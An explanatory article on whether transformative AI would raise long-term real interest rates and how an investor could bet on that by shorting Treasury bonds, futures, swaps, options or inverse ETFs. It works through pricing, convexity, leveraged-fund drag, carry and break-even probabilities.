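# Betting against long-term bonds on the expectation of transformative AI

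## Why transformative AI might raise long-term interest rates

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Economists who model it often consider two extreme outcomes, economic growth of about 30% a year and human extinction. Some of them argue that long-term interest rates would be far higher than they are if investors thought either outcome was near. If they are right, anyone more confident than the market that transformative AI is near could make money by betting against long-term government bonds, because bond prices fall when interest rates rise. They could also borrow at today's long-term fixed rates, which would be cheap if rates later rose. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, set out both ideas in a January 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*.

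### Bonds, prices and yields

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, here a government, promises fixed payments on fixed dates to whoever holds the bond on those dates. The simplest kind makes a single payment when it ends, at maturity. If a bond promises $100 in one year, a buyer who pays $97 for it earns about 3.1%, and a buyer who pays $95 earns about 5.3%. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity. Price and yield move in opposite directions because the promised payment is fixed.

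A rise in yield lowers a bond's price more when the payment is further away. For a payment h years away, the price is the payment divided by (1 + yield)^h. A rise in the yield from 1.6% to 2.6% lowers the price of a one-year bond by less than 1%. The same rise lowers the price of $100 due in 30 years from about $62 to about $46, a loss of about a quarter.

Most bonds are nominal, meaning they pay a fixed number of dollars regardless of inflation. Since 1997 the US Treasury has also sold inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is a real yield, a return after inflation. The argument about AI concerns real yields, since nominal yields can rise just because investors expect more inflation. TIPS yields are a slightly imperfect measure because they include a term premium, the extra return investors expect for holding a long bond instead of a series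 of short ones, and some compensation for TIPS being harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds.

### The Ramsey rule

AI affects real yields through people's willingness to save. Economists summarise the link in an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some horizon, and g is the yearly growth of consumption over the same horizon. The rate at which people discount the future is ρ (rho), which covers both impatience and the chance that they will not be alive to enjoy it. The parameter σ (sigma) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar, called its marginal utility, falls as people grow richer. When a person's consumption doubles, marginal utility falls to a half of its earlier level if σ = 1 and to a quarter if σ = 2.

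The rule follows from a saver's choice. Someone who lends a dollar gives up a dollar of consumption now and gets back 1 + r dollars next year. If she expects to be richer by then, each returned dollar is worth less to her by a factor of (1 + g)^σ. She discounts it by a further factor of 1 + ρ for impatience and the risk of death. She is content with the amount she saves only when interest offsets both discounts, so 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ. For small rates, this is approximately r = ρ + σg.

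Chow and colleagues give an example with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01. If the economy grows 2% a year, the real interest rate is 1% + 2% = 3%, and if everyone knew that 30% growth was coming, it would be 31%. People who expected to become 30% richer each year would want to spend some of that wealth now, so they would save less and try to borrow more. But this year's output is limited and every borrower needs a lender, so the interest rate would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend.

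Extinction risk raises interest rates through ρ. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that nobody survives. A lender then has a 90% chance of being alive to use the repayment, and needs about 11% interest to break even, before any allowance for growth or impatience. In an interview for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compared savings to apples, whose price rises when the supply shrinks. He added that companies borrowing to build data centres also push rates up by increasing the demand for savings.

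The authors prefer interest rates to share prices as a gauge of what investors expect, because both outcomes raise r. Extinction would make shares worthless, and even benign growth has an unclear effect on share prices, since it raises both future profits and the interest rate used to discount them.

Long-term yields should also rise before growth does. If investors knew that growth would be 2% a year for twenty years and 30% a year for the next ten, average growth over the thirty years would be roughly 11%, and under the rule, the 30-year real yield would be about 12% today.

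Uncertainty about consumption growth, by contrast, lowers interest rates. People save more as a precaution against ending up poor, when an extra dollar would be worth most to them. In a common textbook case, where growth follows a lognormal distribution with variance V, the rule becomes r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V. With σ = 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points lowers the interest rate by two percentage points. AI that raised average growth slightly but made it much harder to predict could therefore lower interest rates on balance.

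### The argument of January 2023

The essay appeared on 10 January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT. It contrasted the theory with actual long-term real yields, which were low. The US 30-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%, but it had averaged 0.7% over that year and had been below zero as late as March. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a yield of −2.4%. None of the real yields collected for the essay had ever gone above 5%.

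The 31% rate assumes certainty, which no investor has, so the paper's model uses probabilities instead. Each year, transformative AI has some chance of arriving. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is unaligned (it pursues aims that conflict with human ones) and humanity dies out, and an 85% chance that growth rises permanently to 30% a year. Until then, growth stays at 1.8%. The yearly chances of arrival are based on the timelines of the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who compared trends in computing power with estimates of the computation a human brain performs. Her timelines, once smoothed, give a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052.

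With no prospect of transformative AI, the model's real rate is 2.8% at every horizon, the sum of 1.8% growth and the 1% discount rate. Under the Cotra timelines the 30-year rate is 5.9%, and shorter timelines raise it steeply. The middle column below shows each forecast as an average yearly chance.

| Forecast put into the model | Average yearly chance of arrival | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
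|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1% | 1.1 points |
| Cotra timelines (about 45% by 2043) | 3% | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 ("ten-year timelines") | 7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 ("five-year timelines") | 13% | 13.0 points |

The two right-hand columns nearly match because an extra dollar is worth little to someone already rich from explosive growth, and nothing after extinction. The value of a 30-year bond to its buyer therefore comes mostly from futures in which transformative AI has not arrived. If those futures become 3% less likely each year, the buyer wants about three percentage points more yield. For the same reason, raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% lifts the model's predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

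Even without AI, the model predicts a yield of 2.8%, compared with the actual 1.6%. Simple models of this kind are known to overshoot, so the authors rely on differences between scenarios rather than on levels. That is reasonable when the differences are large. A gap of 13 points would be impossible to miss, which supports their claim that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines. A gap of half a point would be much harder to detect. Real yields had risen by two points during 2022 alone, which the authors attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response, and a move of that size could mask the effect of a modest probability of transformative AI.

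### Later versions and the evidence

The essay offered a first check on the rule by plotting real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Taking the fitted line "far too seriously", as the essay put it, a US yield of 1.6% pointed to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. The observations overlap in time and the four economies move together, so the chart holds less independent information than its number of dots suggests.

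In November 2023 the essay became an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. The paper leaves out the Cotra model. Its worked example starts from growth of 1% instead of 2%, so the real rate now rises from 2% to 31%. The paper also writes the rule as r = ρ + g/σ, where σ is the inverse of the quantity described above, but this changes only the notation.

The main addition is a set of regressions on professional forecasters' ten-year expectations, from a survey that covers 89 countries. On average, one extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate 0.53 points higher. Applying that coefficient to a jump in growth from 2% to 30% gives a rise of about 15 points, which is roughly half of what the worked example gives and still far outside anything on record. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, because the regressions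 exclude every observation in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, to limit the influence of outliers. Expected growth also explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates, and often only 1% or 2%.

No comparable data exist for extinction, so the evidence comes from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less, but they can't be used to estimate how far a market interest rate would move if everybody faced the same risk at once.

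A December 2024 version, titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states more firmly that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates. The 2026 version makes the same central claim. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) cites that version for the view that rapid growth and existential risk would both raise long-term real rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) also draws on it for the point that uncertainty can lower those rates.

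### When fast growth might not raise rates

The Ramsey rule works only if growth makes an extra dollar less valuable, and AI-driven growth might not. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about the 2023 paper, includes this objection from Nicholas Decker. He observes that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar in 2045 could buy medical treatments that no sum can buy now, people might prefer to save their dollars until then, and interest rates would fall. The paper concedes that the link between growth and interest rates could break if growth brings new goods, or if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Extinction risk still raises rates in both cases.

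The prediction that faster growth will raise interest rates also depends on an assumption about who receives the gains. The original essay held that inequality would weaken the effect without removing it, since asset prices give most weight to the wealthiest investors, who would expect to become enormously richer. Caleb Maresca of New York University reaches a different result in a model whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism, in which good news about AI shifts wealth toward owners of risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may come to expect less consumption. Growth of 11% is well short of 30%, so the model does not settle the most extreme case.

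Officials are divided too. The natural rate of interest is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, modelled AI's effect on this rate in its June 2026 annual report. In the model, AI raises the natural rate if it lifts growth, whether modestly or explosively, but the rate ends up below its starting point if automation takes so much income from workers that too few customers remain to justify further investment. Christensen and Rudebusch report that US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, has argued that AI gives the central bank room for lower rates.

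These disputes matter more to investors than to forecasters, because an investor could be right about AI and yields could still stay the same. Andrews and Farboodi find that long-term yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

### The dilemma

The "EMH" in the essay's title is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. Combined with the Ramsey rule and the low yields of early 2023, it leaves two possibilities. Either investors have judged the matter well and transformative AI is probably decades away, or they are badly mistaken, real yields are too low, and there is money to be made. Chow and colleagues lean toward trusting the market but allow that obstacles to trading might keep prices wrong. Halperin still read yields this way in March 2026, although the 30-year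 real yield had by then reached 2.75%. Whether these are the only two possibilities depends on whether anyone can profit by correcting the mistake.

The essay recommends two options to readers who are still convinced that the market is wrong. They can bet that real rates will rise, most simply by shorting long-term government bonds, a position that gains when bond prices fall. Or they can borrow at the low rate and use the money now, for example to fund AI safety research. The bet pays only if other investors change their minds and push yields up early enough for the bettor to collect. Borrowing does not require this, because someone who expects to be either very rich or dead when the loan is due gives up little by promising to repay it.

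## How to short long bonds and what a rise in yields pays

An investor who expects long-term yields to rise can use several instruments that gain when bond prices fall, but they require different amounts of collateral and expose her to different losses. Chow and colleagues pointed private investors to exchange-traded funds, which anyone with a brokerage account can buy. They also mentioned that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about being short 30-year government bonds.

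### Selling a borrowed bond

The most direct method is a short sale. The investor borrows a bond, sells it, and later buys it back to return it to its owner. If the price has dropped from $100 to $80, she keeps $20.

In the Treasury market she usually borrows the bond through a repurchase agreement, or repo. One party sells a security and agrees to buy it back at a set price, often the next day, so the deal works like a secured loan of cash. For the party lending the cash, it is a reverse repo. The short seller takes that side:

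1. She sells a bond that she does not own for $100.
2. She finds an owner of that bond and lends him $100, taking the bond as collateral.
3. She delivers the bond to her buyer, whose $100 covers the loan.
4. To close the position, she buys the bond in the market, returns it to the owner and gets her $100 back with interest.

Fleming and Garbade's *Repurchase Agreements with Negative Interest Rates* gives an example of the interest, in which $10 million lent overnight at 3% a year comes back as $10,000,833. A lender who needs one particular bond has to accept a lower rate than a lender who would take any Treasury security. The gap is normally no more than about a quarter of a percentage point, but it can widen when many people want to short the same bond. In the summer of 2003, ten-year yields rose from about 3.15% to 4.50% in two months, and so many investors shorted the newest ten-year note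 that it became very hard to borrow. By mid-September, some dealers were lending cash at −3% to borrow it. So borrowing a bond can become expensive just when the bet against it is making money.

The seller must also post margin, which is collateral against her possible losses. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, sets a minimum of 6% of market value for Treasury bonds with 20 years or more to run. Brokers can ask for more, or waive the requirement for some large clients, including companies with a net worth of at least $45 million that meet certain disclosure conditions. If the bond's price rises, an ordinary client has to add margin or close the position.

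The short seller's counterparty in the repo is the bond's owner, often a dealer. If he fails to repay her cash, she no longer owes him the bond, so her exposure to him is small. The larger danger is a rise in the bond's price. ICMA, a trade association for the bond market, warns that a short seller's loss is in theory unlimited, while her gain is limited because the price can't fall below zero. For a government bond, the loss has a practical limit, because the price can exceed the sum of the remaining payments only if the yield turns negative. For a 30-year bond that pays $5.40 a year and then $100 at maturity, that sum is $262.

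### Futures and interest-rate swaps

A bond futures contract is an agreement to trade a bond on a later date at a price fixed now. The side that agrees to deliver the bond is short, and gains if the price falls before then. For long bonds, the closest match is the contract described in CME Group's *Ultra U.S. Treasury Bond Futures and Options*, which requires delivery of a Treasury bond with at least 25 years remaining. Each contract covers $100,000 of face value. A short seller who holds the contract to the end delivers a bond through the exchange's clearing house, but most traders close their positions earlier. Contracts expire every quarter, so someone who wants to stay short for longer has to keep replacing them.

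The clearing house stands between the two sides, so neither depends on the other's solvency. It collects margin at the start, then transfers each day's losses from one side to the other in cash. The margin is small compared with the position. According to CME Group's *Treasury futures, options & cash*, the ten-year note contract requires $3,000 of margin and gains or loses $88 for each hundredth of a percentage point that yields move. A fall in yields of about a third of a point would therefore use up the margin, and the short seller owes any loss beyond it. Yields can fall enough in one day to cause a large loss. In a late March 2025 quotation in CME Group's *Ultra U.S. Treasury Bond Futures*, the long-bond contract was up 1.56% on the day, which cost the short side $1,875 per contract.

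In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum, which sets the size of the payments but never changes hands. An investor who expects long-term rates to rise agrees to pay a fixed rate, say 5.4% a year for 30 years, and receives a short-term rate that moves with the market. Suppose the fixed rate on new 30-year swaps then rises to 8.4%. She still pays 5.4%, which saves her $3 a year on each $100 for 30 years. Those savings are worth about $33 when discounted at 8.4%. A short seller would gain the same amount on a 5.4% bond whose yield rose to 8.4%.

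The counterparty is a bank or, for most standard swaps, a clearing house. The investor posts margin at the start and covers losses as they arise. If rates fall, she can lose about as much as she would on a short position in bonds of the same size. Swap rates and Treasury yields can also diverge, so a swap might pay less than shorting Treasuries if Treasury yields rose mainly because the government was borrowing heavily.

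### Put options and inverse funds

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. She pays a premium for this right, posts no margin and can lose only the premium. Suppose a fund of long-term bonds trades at $100 and a put with a strike of $90 costs $4. If the fund is at $67 when the option expires, the put is worth $23 and she has made $19, nearly five times her stake. If the fund is above $90 at expiry, she loses the $4. A clearing house guarantees exchange-traded options, so the seller's solvency matters little to her. Her main risk is that yields rise too late. Listed options seldom run for more than two or three years, so someone who is right about AI but five years early would have to pay the premium repeatedly.

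Inverse funds suit investors who want to avoid margin accounts and expiry dates. The essay named three from ProShares, which aim to deliver a multiple of the daily return on an index of Treasury bonds with more than 20 years to maturity: −1 for TBF, −2 for TBT and −3 for TTT. If the index falls 1% in a day, TTT should gain about 3%.

The funds get most of this exposure from total return swaps with banks. When a fund bets on an index rising, the bank pays it the index's return and receives a short-term interest rate plus a charge, according to *The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs* (Murray and Sammon, 2026). In an inverse fund, the payments are reversed. According to ProShares' *UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury*, TTT had swaps with seven banks and a few futures contracts at the start of October 2026. Its position with Goldman Sachs was larger than the fund's $28 million of net assets.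 The fund keeps its investors' money in cash and short-term securities.

A buyer of these funds can lose no more than she paid, but she could lose all of it. ProShares' *TTT UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury* (2024), a prospectus, warns that a rise of about 33% in the index within one day could wipe out the fund. The index would have to double in a day to wipe out TBF. Long Treasury bonds have never risen nearly that much in a day, so a more realistic danger is that a bank ends its swap with the fund after a sharp move in the index, as the contracts may allow, and the fund can't find a replacement.

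### How far the price falls

A bond's regular interest payment is its coupon, which US Treasury bonds pay in two halves each year. For a bond with a yearly coupon of c dollars, n years to run and a yield of y, the price of $100 of face value is

P = Σ (c/2) / (1 + y/2)^k + 100 / (1 + y/2)^(2n), with the sum running from k = 1 to 2n.

When the coupon rate equals the yield, the price is exactly $100 and the bond trades at par. For quick estimates, investors replace the full formula with an approximation:

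ΔP/P ≈ −D·Δy + ½·C·(Δy)²

Here D is the bond's duration, roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. C is its convexity, which corrects for each further rise in yield lowering the price by less than the one before. Duration is measured in years because it is close to the average wait for the bond's payments, but a short seller doesn't have to wait that long to profit, because the price falls as soon as the yield rises.

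If the yield on a 30-year bond trading at par with a 5.4% coupon rises three points, to 8.4%, the full pricing formula gives a fall of 33%, from $100 to $67.31. Using only the bond's duration of 14.8 gives an estimated fall of 44%, which is far too large for a move of this size. Correcting for its convexity of about 328 reduces the estimate by almost 15 percentage points, to just under 30%, which is slightly too small.

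The error arises because a higher yield shrinks the value of distant payments, which are the ones most sensitive to further rises. The first one-point rise takes $13.26 off the price of this bond. By the time the yield has reached 8.4%, another point takes off only $7.16. For the moves that short AI timelines imply, duration alone becomes useless:

| Rise in yield | New yield | Fall predicted by duration alone | Actual fall |
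|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6.4% | 15% | 13% |
| 3 points | 8.4% | 44% | 33% |
| 6.5 points | 11.9% | 96% | 53% |
| 13 points | 18.4% | 192% | 70% |
| 25.6 points | 31% | 378% | 83% |

The 2023 model predicted the rises of 6.5 and 13 points for ten-year and five-year timelines, and the 31% rate if growth of 30% a year were certain. Even at 31%, the bond is worth about $17, mostly because of the coupons due in the next few years. Someone who shorted it at $100 and left the position alone would gain $83, and could not gain more than $100 however high yields rose.

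This cap makes the short less attractive to people with extreme views. Five-year timelines imply twice as large a rise in yields as ten-year timelines, but only a third more profit. Convexity also makes the short seller's loss from a fall in yields larger than her gain from an equal rise. If the yield on the 5.4% bond fell by three points, the price would rise to about $164 and she would lose $64, nearly twice what she would earn from a three-point rise.

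She can raise the return on her own money by posting less margin. If she posts the minimum of $6, a gain of $33 is more than five times her stake, but a 6% rise in the bond's price would wipe out that stake.

### Nominal and inflation-protected bonds

Most of these instruments are bets on nominal yields. ProShares' index excludes inflation-protected bonds, and the standard futures and swaps follow nominal rates. Nominal yields include expected inflation, so these instruments are also bets on expected inflation, while the argument about AI concerns real yields.

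A change in expected inflation could greatly alter what a short on nominal bonds earns. Suppose the prospect of transformative AI raises real yields by three points but lowers expected inflation by two, because investors expect AI to make many goods cheaper. Nominal yields then rise by one point, and the short on the 30-year bond earns 13%, instead of the 33% it would have earned with expected inflation unchanged. If investors come to expect more inflation, the short makes money even if their views on AI haven't changed.

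Shorting TIPS isolates the real yield better. The investor can borrow and sell either the bonds or shares in LTPZ, a fund that holds long-dated TIPS. Shorting the fund's shares requires more collateral, because the minimum margin for shares priced at $5 or more is generally 30% of their value. Either way, every rise in consumer prices adds to what she owes, because she is short the bonds' inflation protection. Unexpected inflation therefore tends to help someone who is short nominal bonds and hurt someone who is short TIPS.

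### The profit estimates of 2023

The essay estimated what three bets would gain if yields rose by three percentage points, roughly the rise the Cotra timelines implied. All three estimates use only duration. The authors called their Treasury-market figure a first-order approximation and noted that a full bond-pricing model would have to include convexity.

The first estimate, for LTPZ, multiplied a duration of 20 years by a rise in yields of three percentage points to get a 60% fall in price. A 24-year inflation-protected bond priced at par, with the 1.6% real yield of late 2022, has almost the same duration, but its price falls by 43% if its yield rises to 4.6%. A short seller would therefore have made a little over two-thirds of the estimated gain.

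The second estimate was the essay's figure of $1 trillion in potential gains in the US Treasury market. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury securities with an average duration of four years, so a three-percentage-point rise in yields would lower their value by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity accounted for 55% of the market's sensitivity to interest rates. The authors assumed that only those bonds' yields would rise, which reduces the loss to $1.1 trillion, and they rounded this down.

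Convexity lowers the figure further. A 20-year bond at par with a 4% coupon falls by 32% when its yield rises three points, less than the 41% estimated from duration, and the gap is larger for 30-year bonds. If long bonds as a group fall by about three-quarters of the duration estimate, the total is roughly $0.8 trillion.

Bondholders would lose that sum, but short sellers could collect only part of it, because heavy selling would lower the price they got for each additional bond. The positions listed in ProShares' *Short 20+ Year Treasury* and ProShares' *UltraShort 20+ Year Treasury* for September 2026, together with TTT's, come to about $850 million, or roughly a thousandth of that estimated loss. Those funds are a small part of the market, but ordinary investors' bets are also small.

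The third estimate, which the essay called "mouth-watering", was a return of 162% on TTT. The essay multiplied a three-point rise in yields by a duration of 18 and by the fund's leverage of three. A 30-year bond at par with a 3.7% coupon has a duration of 18, but its price falls by only 39% when its yield rises to 6.7%. TTT would earn three times that, or 116%, if the whole rise happened in one day. Over any longer period, the return also depends on the path prices take.

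### Daily resets

TTT is designed to return three times the opposite of the index's return for one day only, so it has to restore its leverage every day. Suppose the fund has $100 of investors' money and is short $300 of bonds. If the index falls 10%, the fund gains $30 and has $130, but its short position shrinks to $270, about twice its assets. To return to three times, it shorts another $120 of bonds. If the index rises 11.1% the next day, back to where it began, the fund loses $43 on its $390 position and ends with $87, a 13% loss over the two days.

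Murray and Sammon (2026), in *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance*, give a general formula for this effect. With P for the level of the index, V for the value of the fund and L for its daily multiple, growth over T years before financing costs and fees is approximately

V_T/V_0 = (P_T/P_0)^L · exp(½(L − L²)σ²T)

where σ is the index's yearly volatility, a measure of how much its returns vary. This σ is unrelated to the one in the Ramsey rule.

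The second factor comes from compounding. On a day when the index returns r, the fund returns Lr, and the logarithm of its value grows by about Lr − ½L²r². L times the index's own logarithmic growth is about Lr − ½Lr². Subtracting this from the fund's growth leaves ½(L − L²)r², and over T years the daily values of r² add up to about σ²T.

For TTT, L is −3 and the exponent is −6σ²T. At a volatility of 15%, the drag is about 13.5% a year in logarithmic terms, which leaves the fund 12.6% lower after one year than the first factor alone would. The drag is 6.75% for TBT and 2.25% for TBF. Inverse funds have more drag than ordinary leveraged funds with the same multiple. For example, a fund with an L of +3 would have half of TTT's drag.

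The assumption of 15% is reasonable, but volatility varies. ProShares reports 17.37% for the five years to May 2024, which would raise TTT's drag to about 18% a year. *ProShares Short 20+ Year Treasury APARCH Volatility Analysis* (2026), from NYU Stern's V-Lab, put TBF's expected volatility at 11.80% in February 2026. TBF moves about as much as the index, so at that level TTT would lose about 8% a year to drag.

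The first factor can more than make up for the second. When bond prices fall steadily, an inverse fund keeps adding to its short position as it gains, so its profits compound. It can therefore gain more than 100%, which is the most an unlevered short can earn if it isn't added to. The return table in ProShares' *TBF Short 20+ Year Treasury* (2023) shows TBF earning 147.5% if the index falls 60% over a year with 10% volatility.

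The formula's result for the essay's example varies widely with how long yields take to rise. The table assumes the index falls 39% in total, with 15% volatility and no interest or fees.

| Time taken by the three-point rise | TBF (−1×) | TBT (−2×) | TTT (−3×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 39% | 77% | 116% |
| One year | 59% | 148% | 277% |
| Five years | 45% | 89% | 120% |
| Ten years | 30% | 35% | 12% |

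The essay's 162% figure is too low if yields rise within a year and too high if the rise takes five years. Over ten years, the fund with the most leverage earns the least.

TTT's record fits this pattern. In 2022, when the index lost 30.76%, the fund gained 152%, well over three times as much. Over the five years to the end of 2023, the index lost 1.80% a year, but TTT lost 7.38% a year despite betting in the right direction. At 15% volatility, and before interest and fees, the index has to fall by about 4.4% a year for TTT to break even.

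## What the short costs while the investor waits

An investor who is short a long-term bond usually loses a little money each year that yields don't change. She owes the bond's owner the coupons, and the interest on her cash usually doesn't cover them. A position's carry is the amount it earns or loses while yields stay the same. Someone who expects yields to jump next spring can almost ignore carry, but over ten years these losses can cancel most of the profit from a three-percentage-point rise.

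### Carry and the break-even rise in yield

For each $100 of bonds sold short, one year's carry in dollars is roughly

carry = r − y − roll-down − fee

Here r is the general repo rate, which she earns on the cash she lends, and y is the bond's yield, both in per cent. The fee is the interest she gives up to borrow one particular bond.

Roll-down is the change in a bond's price that comes from ageing. After a year, a 30-year bond has 29 years left. If 29-year bonds yield slightly less than 30-year ones, its price rises a little, and the short seller loses that amount. On 13 November 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield closed at 5.152% (Morningstar, *10-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.152% This Week*, 2026) and the 30-year yield at 5.480% (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week*, 2026). If yields lay on a straight line between those two points, a 30-year bond's yield would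 fall by about 0.016 percentage points a year as it aged, which would add about 24 cents a year to the price of $100 of bonds. A year earlier, the gap between the two yields was 0.60 points rather than 0.33, so roll-down cost about twice as much. Actual yield curves bend, though, and where yields rise as bonds age, roll-down helps the short seller.

The largest part of carry is normally the difference between r and y. By 25 November the 30-year yield had fallen to 5.234%, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). For every $100 of bonds shorted, a short seller whose cash earns 4% receives $4 over the year, pays $5.23 and loses $1.23.

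She can't avoid this cost by using a different instrument. In a swap, she pays the fixed rate and receives the lower short-term rate. When carry is negative for the short side, a futures contract sells for less than the bond, and she loses money as the contract's price rises toward the bond's before delivery.

A rise in yields can make up for the cost. With a duration of D, the year's profit is approximately

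profit ≈ carry + D·Δy

where Δy is the rise in yield in percentage points. Setting the profit to zero gives the rise she needs to break even:

Δy = (y − r + roll-down + fee) / D

Without the two small terms, the break-even rise is (y − r)/D. It is small because a 30-year bond at par with a yield of 5.234% has a duration of about 15. Repo rates closely track the Federal Reserve's policy rate, so the table gives the break-even rise for several repo rates.

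| Interest on cash | Yearly cost per $100 short | Rise in yield needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.23 | 0.21 points |
| 3% | $2.23 | 0.15 points |
| 4% | $1.23 | 0.08 points |
| 5% | $0.23 | 0.02 points |

A fee of a quarter of a point and 24 cents of roll-down would together add about 0.03 points to each figure in the last column.

Any one year's result depends far more on market moves than on carry. The 30-year yield fell by 0.058 percentage points on 25 November alone and by 0.245 points over eight trading days. The eight-day fall cost short sellers almost 4%. Those moves can reverse, but carry keeps accumulating in the same direction as long as short-term rates stay below long-term ones.

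The short seller also can't control r. If the Fed cut its policy rate by one point and long yields didn't move, she would lose another dollar a year on every $100. AI itself could lead to such a cut if the Fed acts on Kevin Warsh's view that the technology leaves room for lower rates.

Waiting costs little when the yield curve is flat, with short-term rates close to long-term ones, and a lot when it is steep. At the start of 2010, the 30-year yield was about 4.6% and overnight rates were close to 0.1%. A short seller lost about $4.50 a year on each $100 and needed yields to rise by about 0.28 points a year to break even, or 2.8 points over a decade if the gap lasted that long. The curve was flat for part of the period (in mid-2019 the 30-year yield was about 2.5% and overnight rates about 2.4%), but the 30-year yield ended 2021 at only about 1.9%. For most of those twelve years, short sellers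 were paying to hold a position that was also losing money because yields had fallen.

### The term premium and the rise already priced in

A long-term yield is roughly the average short-term rate investors expect over the bond's life, plus the term premium. A gap between long-term and short-term rates can therefore come from expected changes in short-term rates or from the term premium, and these two causes have very different consequences for a short seller.

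A 30-year yield of 5.23% is 1.23 points above a cash rate of 4%. If the whole gap exists because investors expect short-term rates to rise, they also expect the 30-year yield to rise by about 0.08 points in the first year, which would cover the short seller's carry. She then breaks even on average if their forecast is right on average, and loses $1.23 per $100 of bonds shorted only if the expected rise doesn't come.

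Now suppose investors expect short-term rates to stay at 4% and the whole gap is term premium. Nobody expects the long-term yield to rise, so no expected gain offsets the carry. The short seller pays the bond's owner an extra 1.23% a year for taking the risk that its price will fall. Her expected return is negative in every year when investors learn nothing new about AI. The term premium can also be negative, typically when investors want long bonds as insurance against a recession, and then her expected return while she waits is positive.

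To profit, the investor needs yields to rise by more than the market already allows for, an amount she can work out from today's prices. Suppose that on 13 November 2026 she shorted $100 of the 30-year bond and bought $100 of the ten-year note, treating both as trading at par. Each year she pays $5.48 and receives about $5.15. With interest at the ten-year rate, the annual shortfall of 33 cents adds up to about $4.20 by November 2036. The note then repays her $100, and she has to buy back the bond, which has 20 years left. She breaks even if it costs about $95.80, a yield of 5.84%.

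Economists call a future yield implied by today's prices in this way a forward rate. Yields have to end up above it for her to make money, though it isn't a pure forecast because it includes the term premium. If 20-year bonds yield 5.7% in 2036, she will have lost money even though she was right that long-term yields would rise. The required rise is modest, however, compared with the three percentage points implied by the Cotra timelines. This bet is fairly favourable when the yield curve is flat, as in November 2026.

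### How likely the repricing has to be

The cost of waiting and the gain from a jump in yields can be combined into an expected return. Let p be the probability that the 30-year yield rises by three points within T years, and let G be the gain on $100 of bonds when it does. For a par bond that starts at 5.234%, G is about $33. Let c be the yearly cost of waiting. The investor keeps replacing her bond with a new 30-year one, and she closes the position after the jump or after T years, whichever comes first. If the jump is equally likely at any point in the period, she will on average have paid half of the total cost when it arrives. Then

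expected profit = p·(G − cT/2) − (1 − p)·cT

and the probability at which she breaks even is

p = cT / (G + cT/2)

| Interest on cash | Break-even chance within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| 4% | 7% | 17% | 31% |
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 7% |

With the steep curve of early 2010, the ten-year figure would have been almost 80%.

In the model, the trade looks better to people who expect transformative AI soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, is one of them. In a letter dated 24 November 2026, he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (reported in Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*). Suppose an investor who shares this view sees a 40% chance that long-term yields will rise three points within two years. With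 cash at 4%, her expected profit is about $11 on each $100 of bonds, and she would break even if the chance were only 7%.

An investor with longer timelines might assign a 20% chance to the same rise within ten years. Her expected loss is about $4. If cash earned 5%, she would have an expected gain of almost $5, so the slope of the yield curve matters as much to her as her opinion about AI.

The investor can also calculate her break-even point without a deadline. If the jump has the same chance h of happening every year, she gains hG a year on average and pays c, so she breaks even when h = c/G. With cash at 4%, that is 3.7% a year. A rough comparison with the forecasts used in the 2023 essay assumes that yields jump only when transformative AI arrives. Ten-year timelines then give a yearly chance of about 7%, well above break-even. The Cotra timelines give 3%, slightly below it, and a 20%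 chance by 2043 gives 1.1%, far below it. The bet would do better if investors saw AI coming some years ahead, because yields would jump sooner. It would do worse if they never saw it coming, or if people stopped trading bonds first.

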